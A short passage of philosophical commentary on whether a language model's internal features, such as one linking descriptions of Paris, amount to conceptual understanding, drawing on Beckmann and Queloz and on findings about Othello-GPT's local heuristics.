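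How much understanding this amounts to also depends on what else the model does. Beckmann and Queloz expect models to use simple rules of thumb alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. Othello-GPT seems to be an example, since later work found that it tracks the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure. A model could therefore have a feature that connects every description of Paris and still answer some questions about Paris from memorised phrases.

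Finally, conceptual understanding may not depend on whether the Paris feature represents the city. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand things without representations directed at the world. If so, a feature that represents only what people say and believe about Paris could still connect the city's many descriptions in the way Beckmann and Queloz have in mind.
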